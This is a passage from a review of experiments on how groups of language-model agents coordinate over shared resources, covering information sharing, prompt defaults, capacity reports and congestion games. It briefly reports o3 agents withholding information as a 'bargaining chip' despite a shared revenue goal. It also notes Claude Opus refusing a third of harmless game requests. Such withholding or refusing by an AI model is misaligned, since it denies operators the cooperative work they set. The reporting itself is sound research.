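| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

With the same goal in the prompt, the models achieved between 6% and 79% of what was possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting and submitting. o3 had the opposite problem, reaching 95% when the system sent information for it but only 15% when it had to decide whether to send. The agents' written reasoning supports this, as about 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market.

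The separation is less clear for o3-mini. It reached 50% when it made its own requests and 17% when the system made them. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate, but o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary condition and almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. Automatic requests probably changed its behaviour, perhaps by giving it too many messages to handle.

The explicit procedure had three steps: request everything you need from the agents who have it, send information to agents who request it, and submit tasks as soon as you can. It changed no payoffs, but it roughly doubled the output of GPT-5-mini and raised DeepSeek-R1 from 46% to 82%. It helped o3 much less. That model responded better to a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information it sent. The other seven models all did better with the procedure than with the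 bonus.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that procedures help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that lack the will to cooperate. GPT-5-mini is an exception, because its weakness was in sending, yet the procedure helped it more than the bonus did. One of the procedure's three steps is an instruction to send, so the procedure may also increase willingness to cooperate. If so, some apparent unwillingness is a failure to see that "maximize the system's revenue" includes answering colleagues.

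The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only five runs. With the goal alone, GPT-5-mini completed 78.7 ± 8.6 tasks in the main results, but an appendix lists 75.2 ± 33.7 for the same setting. Larger groups also completed a smaller share of the maximum possible tasks. With twenty agents instead of ten, the maximum rose to 400, but DeepSeek-R1 completed only 82, slightly fewer than the appendix lists for ten agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed 73% of the maximum.

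Better models did not reliably cooperate more. Output had almost no correlation with general ability, measured by a public chatbot ranking (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. All eight date from 2025, so we can infer little about current models from their ranking.

Other parts of the prompt also affected output. The prompt normally included a board showing every agent's revenue, which might encourage competition. In one condition, Yadav and colleagues removed the board, public system messages, and the agents' earlier notes. Output rose by 29% for o3-mini and fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the uncertainty ranges for Claude overlap. Since all three changed at once, the board may not have been the cause.

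### The effect of a single sentence

Small changes in wording can shift an agent's choice even when the goal stays the same. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models to play one of four users of a shared resource. Each user takes between 0 and 30 tokens, and when the group takes X in total, each token is worth

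2.3 − 0.025X.

The group earns most when each user takes 11.5 tokens. In equilibrium each takes 18.4, which reduces the group's earnings to 64% of the maximum. If the group takes 92 or more, the tokens are worthless.

The experiment varied a *default*, a choice that the prompt has already filled in and the model may change. For example, the prompt might contain the line "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. These described the value as pre-selected and changeable, described it as pre-filled, invited the model to "select whatever number you prefer", or presented the value as the system's suggestion. Montero-Porras and colleagues measured how much the default raised the probability that the model would choose that number.

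On average, the increase was 0.53 with "pre-selected", 0.70 with "pre-filled", 0.42 with the invitation to choose freely and 0.70 with the system's suggestion. Individual models changed far more. Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with a probability of 0.27 when the prompt called it "pre-selected", 0.90 with "pre-filled" and zero with the invitation to choose freely. If all four users took 26, they would ruin the resource. Llama 3.3 70B practically never chose 26, but it chose a default of 18 almost every time unless the prompt invited it to choose freely.

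Telling the agent that it may pick any number weakened sensible defaults as much as harmful ones. An operator who fills in a sustainable request and then adds this reminder could undo much of the benefit.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, but their averages don't quite support this. The averages for the four wordings differ by at most 0.29, while results for different models and defaults under the same wording have a standard deviation of about 0.4. In a second game, in which users contribute to a common fund, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly reacted to the default under any wording. It seems safer to say that the effect depends on the combination of model and wording, so a result for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase.

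The experiment recorded a single choice, without other players or feedback, and with reasoning switched off in the GPT models. It therefore doesn't show whether a good default would protect a resource over many rounds. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people in which the effect of a default on extraction faded over repeated rounds once the default was gone.

### When an instruction is enough

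Prompt wording is most likely to help when one operator writes all the prompts and can name an action that each agent can take alone. The procedure for sharing information met both conditions, as did the sentence that Piatti and colleagues added in the fishing game, which gave the sustainable limit as well as a moral argument. For the five services, the equivalent instruction would be "request 4", which Huang and colleagues did not test. With that instruction, the agents would not have to guess what the others will do.

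The instruction would not remove the incentive to request 8, so it would work only to the extent that the model follows it at the expense of its own score. It would also go out of date easily. If a sixth service joined the server and requested 4 like the rest, the load would rise to 24 and each service would receive 2.78. If the agents belong to different operators, each operator gains by leaving the instruction out of its own prompt.

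An operator who relies on wording should therefore test the exact prompt and model together, in a group of realistic size, and test again whenever the prompt, model or group size changes. Where overload would cause serious problems, a limit that the server enforces is safer, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such hard limits may be necessary. A cap of 4 per agent, for example, would keep the five services' total load at or below 20 under any prompt.

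## Does it help to tell agents how much capacity there is?

The instruction "request 4" would suit the five services only because somebody had already divided 20 by five. An operator can instead use a *capacity-aware prompt*, which tells an agent the limit, the current load or the state of the shared resource and lets the agent decide, without changing its objective.

Different kinds of information help agents avoid different errors. An agent that knows the limit C knows the total load at which the service will overload, but not how much it can safely request. If it also knows the number of users N, it can calculate an equal share, C/N. Recent load data can show that one server is full while another is idle. A description of how capacity may change helps an agent judge an old report, since a server that was down a few minutes ago may be working again.

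Information can help an agent only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that knows the limit may still gain by exceeding it, as in the first five-agent game.

### Sixteen jobs and a late report

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each. Each job needs one successful request within four rounds. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. If a server receives too many requests, a lottery decides which ones succeed. Each agent's instructions are to complete its own client's jobs, and they set no goal for the group.

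Server B can complete two jobs in every round. Server A is down for the first two rounds and then recovers to a capacity of six. The agents read a status report that is two rounds late, so it shows A at six in the first two rounds and at zero in the last two. With perfect play, the agents would finish all 16 jobs in time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of the deadlines. This is close to the 62.5% missed if every agent tries A in the first round and uses only B after that, in which case six jobs finish.

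Ezaki and colleagues tried adding one of two short texts to the prompt. The first (69 words) describes how A can recover. A starts at zero or six, may rise from zero to six once, and never falls again. The text does not give the time or probability of recovery. The second (73 words) repeats rules already in the prompt, including that reports may be old and that capacity may change. Missed deadlines fell to 6.8% with the first text, but only to 51.6% with the second. A repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same results.

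An agent learns from the reminder that a reported zero may be out of date, but from the description it also learns what the value may be now. An agent that knows A can recover permanently has a reason to try it again.

This was the largest improvement in the experiment. Ezaki and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and varied two other features of the prompt. An expanded status report gave each server its own timestamp and labelled the figures as delayed. Some agents also saw *request counts*, the numbers of requests, successes and rejections at each server in the previous round. The table shows the percentage of deadlines missed.

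| Model | Status report | Request counts | Basic prompt | With reminder | With recovery description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Compact | Shown | 60.9 | 51.6 | 6.8 |
| Luna | Compact | Hidden | 63.5 | 68.2 | 56.3 |
| Luna | Expanded | Shown | 46.9 | 62.0 | 15.6 |
| Luna | Expanded | Hidden | 58.9 | 61.5 | 15.1 |
| Haiku | Compact | Shown | 20.8 | 25.0 | 3.1 |
| Haiku | Compact | Hidden | 62.5 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
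| Haiku | Expanded | Shown | 19.8 | 51.0 | 2.6 |
| Haiku | Expanded | Hidden | 74.0 | 73.4 | 40.1 |

The description helped in all eight settings, though it hardly helped Luna when it had a compact report and no request counts. In six of the eight, agents with the reminder missed more deadlines than agents with the basic prompt. Longer instructions about the report therefore did not make up for leaving out the description.

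### Discovering capacity and using it

A group has to discover that capacity exists, use it, and divide its requests so that none is wasted. Ezaki and colleagues separated these steps by scripting the early rounds.

To test whether agents would discover that a server had recovered, the researchers sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let them choose freely for the remaining 12 rounds. A had just recovered, but no agent had tried it. Without the recovery description, agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With the description and the compact report, they chose it in about 1% of decisions. With the expanded report, Luna chose A in 58.3% of decisions and Haiku in 99.3%. A separate test found that a timestamp for each server, with matching wording in the instructions, produced most of this effect. The agents needed to know that recovery was possible, and they also needed a report that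 made it obvious how old the zero for A was.

To test whether agents would use evidence of a change, the script had one agent succeed at A in the third round. The other nine either saw a record of that success or did not. Haiku with only the reminder always chose A when it saw the record and never did otherwise. The same model could therefore fail to discover a change on its own but act immediately on evidence of it.

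### Nine jobs and eight places

In the final round of this test, nine jobs remain, A can complete six and B can complete two. If m agents choose A and the others choose B, the number of jobs that finish is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs finished | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 67% | – |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% |
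| 7 | 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 100% | 50% |

When all nine agents choose A, six jobs finish and B is idle. Any one agent could then raise its chance of success from 67% to 100% by moving to B, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, and no agent would have to sacrifice anything to improve it. But all nine have the same prompt and cannot see one another's choices, so any reason for one to move applies to all of them. If all nine moved, only two jobs would finish.

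Agents can do better by choosing at random. If each independently chooses A with probability 0.74, an average of 7.40 jobs finish, which is the most that independent choices can achieve. The average stays below eight because the number of agents at A varies by chance. If purely selfish agents knew the capacities and the number of competitors, they would be in equilibrium when each chose A with probability 0.81. An average of 7.29 jobs would then finish, so self-interest alone would lower the average by only 0.11 jobs here.

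Ezaki and colleagues ran this final round with 24 groups for each of five models. All the agents had the recovery description and the expanded report. The table shows the average number of jobs finished. In the last column, each agent also saw its own random number, with no instruction on how to use it.

| Model | Success at A withheld | Success at A shared | Success shared, plus a private number |
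|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Once the success was public, every model left capacity unused. Four sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. Gemini used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to the smaller one. Sharing the success greatly helped Sol, which almost never tried A otherwise. For the other four models, the planned statistical test found no significant change, because many of their agents were already choosing A and the news mostly changed where the crowding occurred.

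Fresher reports did not solve this problem. When Ezaki and colleagues shortened the delay to one round, the ordinary report showed that A had recovered, and Haiku sent all nine requests to A even without the record of success.

### Competitor counts, rules and private numbers

The prompts in the final round did not mention that nine agents were still competing. Adding this count made no difference to Haiku, which chose A every time. Luna's response depended on the layout of the report. With the compact version, adding the count raised the share choosing A from 71% to 92%, and the average number of finished jobs fell from 7.67 to 6.75. With the expanded version, it lowered the share from 100% to 80%, and finished jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.42. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) told agents the limit, the number of users and recent attendance. The agents still overloaded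 their resource more often than random choices matched to capacity would have.

Agents can learn from a count that some of them should go elsewhere, but not which ones. Ezaki and colleagues therefore tried a rule in which each agent had a private random number between 0 and 1. Agents with a number below 0.22, roughly two in nine, had to choose B, and the others could choose freely. Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also chose B.

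A complete rule sent everyone else to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They could not have done better under this rule, because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. Luna finished 7.42 under the complete rule and 7.67 under the partial one. In this later test, the agents also knew that there were nine of them. Knowing this may have helped the Luna agents that the partial rule left free to choose to compensate, but the random numbers had also changed.

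When each agent had its own number, Sol and Gemini improved even without a rule. In one test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. The prompt called the number a "private draw", which may have suggested this use.

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the number itself helped or the differences between agents did. They generated 24 numbers and distributed them in two ways. In one condition, all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other, each member saw a different one. Each number appeared equally often in both conditions, so the two sets of prompts were identical except for how they were grouped.

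With distinct numbers, both Sol and Gemini finished 7.25 jobs on average. With identical numbers, Sol finished 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. The overall share of requests to A hardly differed between the conditions. Sol's agents responded to a shared number in the same way, and in 7 of 24 groups most of them sent their requests to B at the same time, where only two could succeed.

Haiku chose A in every decision, regardless of grouping. Luna chose B in 4 of 216 decisions with distinct numbers and in none with identical numbers, which was not a significant difference. The grouping test did not include Opus, which in the five-model test had refused a third of the requests that contained a private number.

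Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, also found that agents may ignore such a number. In their game, 11 Gemini agents choose between two sides, and the less crowded side wins. The stronger model lost its advantage once several agents ran it. Giving agents private numbers that they could use or disregard did not restore that advantage, and few choices followed the numbers. An operator who wants random numbers to spread demand should therefore tell agents exactly which number leads to which choice.

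### Recent load can start a stampede

Before introducing the failure, Ezaki and colleagues ran the two servers at constant capacities of six jobs per round for A and two for B. When Luna's agents could see the previous round's request counts, all 16 went to A first. The ten that A rejected saw that B had been idle and all went there. The remaining eight then returned to A. Every job still finished in time, but after an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.83 when the counts were hidden.

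The same counts helped during recovery. With the basic prompt and the expanded report, Haiku missed 19.8% of deadlines when it could see the counts and 74.0% when it could not, because a success at A appeared in the counts before it reached the status report. Seeing recent load can thus help a group discover capacity but make the group worse at dividing that capacity.

The same three researchers study a simpler form of load report in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads each day, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes. Every prompt includes an instruction to consider how others may react to the same information.

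| Daily message to all agents | Typical travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| No report | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without a report, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the congestion moved with them. The tip brought them close to an even split. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended run.

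Giving agents more information did not consistently help or hurt. Adding yesterday's times to the tip raised travel time from 64 to 80 minutes, but adding them to the tip with the warning lowered it from 95 to 86. In groups of 20, travel time was 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the other 15 got yesterday's times, which was better than giving either message to everyone. The few agents that avoided the emptier road offset the many that rushed to it.

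The size of the effect varies by model. The warning added only about three minutes to travel time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before choosing, travel time under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna agents, at the default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road when given only the tip. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with either yesterday's times or the warning, because some people regularly followed the report and others regularly avoided the road it favoured.

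Reports about individual agents can cause similar trouble. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of the others' past choices each of ten agents could see. Welfare tended to fall as agents saw more in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only when uncrowded, and in two games that tempt agents to rely on others' contributions to a common good. In three games where the agents' interests largely coincide, more information raised welfare or left it about the same. Ilami and Heydari used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only one congestion game, so their results are a reason to test such reports before using them but don't support a general rule against them.

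The format of the information matters too. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. When the agents saw a full transcript of earlier rounds, the emptier route carried about 15% of them on average. When they saw a summary instead, it carried about 40%, much closer to an even split.

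A second game added a shortcut that is always at least as good for the individual driver. But if all drivers take it, each has a cost of 360, compared with 300 if they ignore it and split evenly. When the agents received a summary of their own past choices and of how much better the best choice would have been, nearly all of them took the shortcut. The clearer information helped each agent find its own best choice but left the group worse off.

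### When crowding costs nothing

Crowding onto one server wastes work only if the other server's capacity was needed. Suppose n jobs remain, h rounds are left, and servers A and B can complete a and b jobs per round. If every agent always chooses A, the number of jobs that fail unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

The first term is the number of jobs both servers together could finish before the deadline, and the second is the number A could finish alone. Ezaki and colleagues tested the formula in four versions of the two-server game. In each version, B could finish two jobs per round.

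| Jobs left | Capacity of A | Rounds left | Best possible | Finished if all choose A | Lost to crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Once told of the success at A, Haiku chose A in every decision, and its losses matched the last column exactly. Luna also lost nothing when only six jobs remained or when there was a second round. With A at three, however, sharing the success reduced Luna's average from 4.71 to 3.75 finished jobs, because too many agents chose a server that could serve only a third of them.

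The formula counts only jobs that miss the deadline. With two rounds left, crowding still postpones three jobs to the last round, whereas a good split would postpone only one. This extra delay matters if users are waiting, but not if the work can run overnight.

An operator can use the formula to decide whether giving agents information is enough. If the server that agents are likely to prefer can handle all the remaining jobs in time, the operator only needs to tell them that it works. If it can't, the jobs need to go to different servers. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one by one and subtracts each from the remaining capacity. They also propose comparing this AI with an ordinary scheduling program that has the same information, since the program may do just as well.

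## Why do agents with a common goal still collide, and do more capable ones collide less?

Unlike a scheduler that assigns jobs one by one, a shared objective doesn't determine which agent acts. Suppose four agents share the goal of getting a task done exactly once. Any of them could do it, but if they are identical copies, a reason for one to do it applies to all four, as it did to the nine agents choosing between two servers.

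Yuan and colleagues observed this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Copies of one model that acted only on their shared view of the kitchen all went to the same station, and none prepared what that station needed. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents explored a grid and learned from their neighbours' results. They would have covered more ground by spreading out, but 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid. Telling the agents to randomise their first move raised the average payoff by 9.44 points.

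Randomising is less reliable than a rota, though, since a rota that names one agent succeeds every time. If each of the four agents acts independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one acts is 4p(1 − p)³. This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 27/64, or 42%. At that probability, nobody acts in 32% of cases, and two or more agents act in the remaining 26%.

### The El Farol problem

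In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur turned this difficulty into a game about El Farol, a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that people can't make arrangements in advance or know each other's plans, so they guess from past attendance. A forecast that everyone believes will turn out wrong. For example, if they all expect an empty bar, they all go and fill it.

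In the version that Mori and Johnson gave to AI agents, each of N agents decides in every round whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C. They compare the results with a baseline in which each agent ignores the past and requests with probability C/N. The average load then equals capacity (N × C/N = C), but the actual load varies by chance, so these agents still overload the resource in some rounds.

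With three agents and a capacity of one, each requests with probability 1/3:

- the chance of no requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27
- the chance of exactly one is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27
- the chance of overload is what remains, 7/27, or 25.9%.

With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests with probability 1/2. More than two agents request in 5 of the 16 equally likely cases (four cases with three requests and one with four), so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

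A group can do better than the baseline. With three agents, the baseline also leaves the resource idle in 8/27 of rounds, about 30%. A lower request probability would reduce overload but leave the resource idle more often, whereas agents that took turns would avoid both problems. The baseline shows what agents can achieve by requesting at random with a well-chosen probability, so a group that overloads the resource more often and wastes at least as much capacity gains nothing from its reasoning.

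### Four agents that share one loss

Each El Farol agent looks after its own payoff, so self-interest could explain the collisions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, removed that explanation by giving four agents a single loss to minimise together. Each agent either participates or doesn't, and the group's loss is

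(f − q)²,

where f is the fraction that participates and q is a target, here 1/3. The agents can't communicate or see one another's choices, and the prompt doesn't mention how many of them there are.

| Agents participating | f | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.444 |

The best outcome is for exactly one agent to participate. Without assigned roles, the expected loss depends on how often the agents participate and on how closely their choices match. Suppose each of n agents participates with probability q, the right average rate. The average of f is then q, so the expected loss is simply the variance of f. Each agent's choice (1 or 0) has variance q(1 − q). If any two choices have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρq(1 − q). There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances to add up, and because f is the sum of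 the choices divided by n, the total has to be divided by n²:

expected loss = q(1 − q)/n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For four agents and q = 1/3, this gives a loss of 0.056 if the agents choose independently (ρ = 0) and 0.222 if they all make the same choice (ρ = 1). Assigning one agent to participate gives a loss of 0.007, an eighth of that from independent choices.

Correlation between agents' choices increases the expected loss more in larger groups. With 1,000 agents, independent choices nearly cancel out and the loss falls to 0.0002. With a correlation of only 0.2, the loss is still 0.045, because the part caused by correlation doesn't shrink as the group grows.

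Ezaki and colleagues then changed one line of the prompt. This line might contain a string of 32 digits and letters, the kind of identifier that software uses to label agents or records, but the prompt didn't tell the agents to use it. The table shows the average loss over 64 groups per condition.

| Line in the prompt | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.076 |
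| A different random identifier for each agent | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| A different random number for each agent | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| One random identifier shared by all four | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.092 |
| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.060 |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.062 |

Sol and Gemini mostly read the identifier as a number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own identifier, this rule worked like an independent random draw for each agent, and losses were close to the expected 0.056. When all four had the same identifier, the rule usually gave them the same answer, so all or none participated in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The losses imply correlations of about 0.9 for Sol, 0.85 for Gemini, and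 0.2 for Luna, which followed the rule less consistently.

The participation rate was still 36% for Sol and 32% for Gemini, so an operator who checked only that rate would have noticed nothing.

Identifiers created in the same millisecond caused a different failure. Each is unique, but they all begin with the time of creation, which for a date in 2026 puts their value at about 1/157 of the range. As a result, Sol and Gemini participated more than 90% of the time. Almost all the loss came from this excessive rate rather than from correlation. Giving agents different inputs is therefore not enough if the part the model uses is the same.

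The agents were numbered 1 to 4, so they could have reached a nearly perfect solution by having only agent 1 participate, but none of the models found it. Sol's agents 1 to 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, respectively. They could hardly have known that one participant was best, since nobody had told them the size of the group.

Without an identifier, Gemini never participated. Summaries of its reasoning from an earlier screening test show that it often expected identical agents with identical prompts to choose alike, and thought it better for nobody to participate than for everybody to. This is right if the agents always match, because the loss is then 0.111 if nobody participates and 0.444 if everybody does. An agent can therefore understand the problem well and still have no way to solve it.

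### Telling agents to randomise

Telling agents to choose at random reduced the harm from sharing an identifier but did not eliminate it. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence requiring each agent to participate with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Without this instruction, sharing an identifier raised the loss by 0.17 for both Sol and Gemini, compared with private identifiers. With it, sharing an identifier still raised the loss by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini, and more than 60% of groups were unanimous. When the prompt contained the instruction but no identifier, Sol participated in only 3% of its answers and Gemini in none.

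Sharing a string added less loss when the prompt called it a record's identifier instead of an agent's. The added loss roughly halved for Sol and nearly disappeared for Gemini, but Gemini had mostly stopped participating, and 59% of Sol's groups were still unanimous. Agents that saw both their own identifier and a shared record's identifier relied mainly on their own, which kept their loss low.

Giving each agent its own random number worked best, much as distinct numbers had helped some models in the two-server task. In all 768 answers, the three models participated exactly when the number was below 1/3. The resulting loss of 0.051 is about what independent choices can achieve, but it is still seven times the loss with one assigned agent, so assigning roles is better when an operator can do it.

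These were single decisions in groups of four, without feedback. Agents that see the results of earlier rounds might learn to take different roles, or they might all react to the same history in the same way.

### Do larger models overload more?

Mori and Johnson argue that greater capability makes collisions worse. With four agents and a capacity of two, their larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Their smaller models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for the random baseline. Mori and Johnson suggest that models that reason alike from the same recent history make their requests at the same time.

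The comparison is weak evidence for this because the 43 runs differed in capacity, number of agents, method of randomisation and "personality" as well as in model size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the result. In runs with three agents, a capacity of one and only larger models, overload ranged from 25% when the prompt described the agents as cautious to 89% when it described them as optimistic. This difference of 64 percentage points is much larger than the 19-point difference between larger and smaller models.

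The agents in those three-agent runs acted almost independently. Mori and Johnson calculated an effective number of independent agents, which is 1 if all three always move together and 3 if their choices are uncorrelated, and found values between 2.88 and 2.98. The optimistic agents overloaded the resource because each requested too often.

The agents' objective may also explain much of the gap between the models and the baseline. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own total score. It scores +1 if it requests and the load stays within capacity, or if it holds back and the others cause an overload. Otherwise it scores −1. The goal does not include avoiding overload, and an agent that holds back gains a point only when an overload happens.

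We can work out what four selfish agents would do if each requested independently with the same probability p. Requesting succeeds if at most one of the other three requests, which has probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). Holding back succeeds only if all three others request, which has probability p³. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

1 − 3p² + p³ = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.653. The resource is then overloaded in 56.8% of rounds, slightly more often than with the smaller models. Their result therefore needs no correlation and no lack of intelligence to explain it.

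The larger models exceeded even this rate, but the scoring rule also allows a worse equilibrium, in which the same three agents request the resource and overload it in every round. All three lose each time, but if only one held back, it would still lose, because the load would fall to two. The published averages don't show whether the larger models settled into something similar.

### Seven very small models

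Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the ingredients of a group one at a time. Seven agents compete for a resource with a capacity between one and six. They run on language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a phone or a car, and these models don't reason about the game. Each receives a list of recent loads and predicts the next number. A program converts the prediction into a probability g that the load will stay within capacity. The agent then requests with probability

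d · g + (1 − d)(1 − g),

where d is its disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, agents request with probability C/N, as in the random baseline. The others add learning (d changes with success), different models, both, or both plus a tendency to form groups of agents with similar dispositions.

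When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the simplest group had the fewest overloads, and identical models that learned had the most. Group formation reduced overload in this range, by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of two. Johnson attributes this to the size of the blocs that move together. The variance of the load is proportional to 7² = 49 if all seven agents act as one, but to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if they split into blocs of three, three and one.

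When capacity was more than about half the number of agents, the ranking reversed. The groups with different models and learning had almost no overloads, and forming blocs made things slightly worse. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

But much simpler agents would produce the same reversal. The table compares the baseline with seven agents that each toss a fair coin, regardless of capacity. The percentages follow from the binomial distribution.

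| Capacity | Overload if each requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each requests with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to a capacity of three and better from four onwards. The two columns therefore cross at about half the number of agents, as Johnson's curves do. At a capacity of one, the groups that formed blocs overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coins.

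The starting dispositions probably explain this similarity. In the groups that combined different models with learning, the seven dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. If all seven models make the same forecast, the formula above gives an average request probability of exactly 1/2, whatever the capacity. Learning can change this later, but Johnson reports that about three or four agents still made requests at higher capacities in the groups with blocs. These groups therefore had low overload at capacities of five and six partly because they left units unused.

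The simplest group's request rate was also set to match capacity, an advantage unrelated to its simplicity. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for matching the request rate to capacity than for choosing a less intelligent model. It also provides little evidence about agents that can read a capacity limit and reason about it.

### Tests on newer models

Results for newer models are mixed. Chong and colleagues report the clearest case of a stronger model doing worse. In their 11-agent game, agents on the less crowded side score +1 and the others −1. Groups containing only Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 0.40 points per agent per round, while groups of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26. Agents choosing sides by coin flip would lose 0.25 on average, so the smaller model did about as well as chance and the stronger one did worse.

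Correlation between the agents' choices explains this result. The Pro agents' choices had an average correlation of 0.16, and the Flash-Lite agents' choices were uncorrelated. For the Pro agents, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ from the shared-loss game predicts that the variance of the imbalance between the two sides should be 2.6 times what it would be if they chose independently, and Chong and colleagues measured 2.59.

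Yet a single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents scored 0.11 points more per round than they did, though this difference is within the margin of error. When six of the eleven agents were Pro, they scored 0.33 points less per round than the other five. Six agents are a majority, so when they favor the same side, they tend to lose together. These numbers come from two or three runs per setting.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in two-player games. The researchers told each model that the other player was a copy of itself, and scored the results from −1 (the worst possible) through 0 (the equilibrium benchmark) to 1 (the best possible). In games that reward players for choosing differently, several small open models scored below −0.5 because both copies made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies that used the same probabilities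 could not score that high in the two-option version, so Luna must have used some difference between the players' positions, perhaps that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

Among the 11 open models, size didn't predict success. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested these models in congestion games with two teams of two or three agents. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.49, but most of the others fell below the benchmark. With three options, even these two scored slightly below it. The two strongest models were too expensive to test in the team games, so their success with one partner may not carry over to larger groups.

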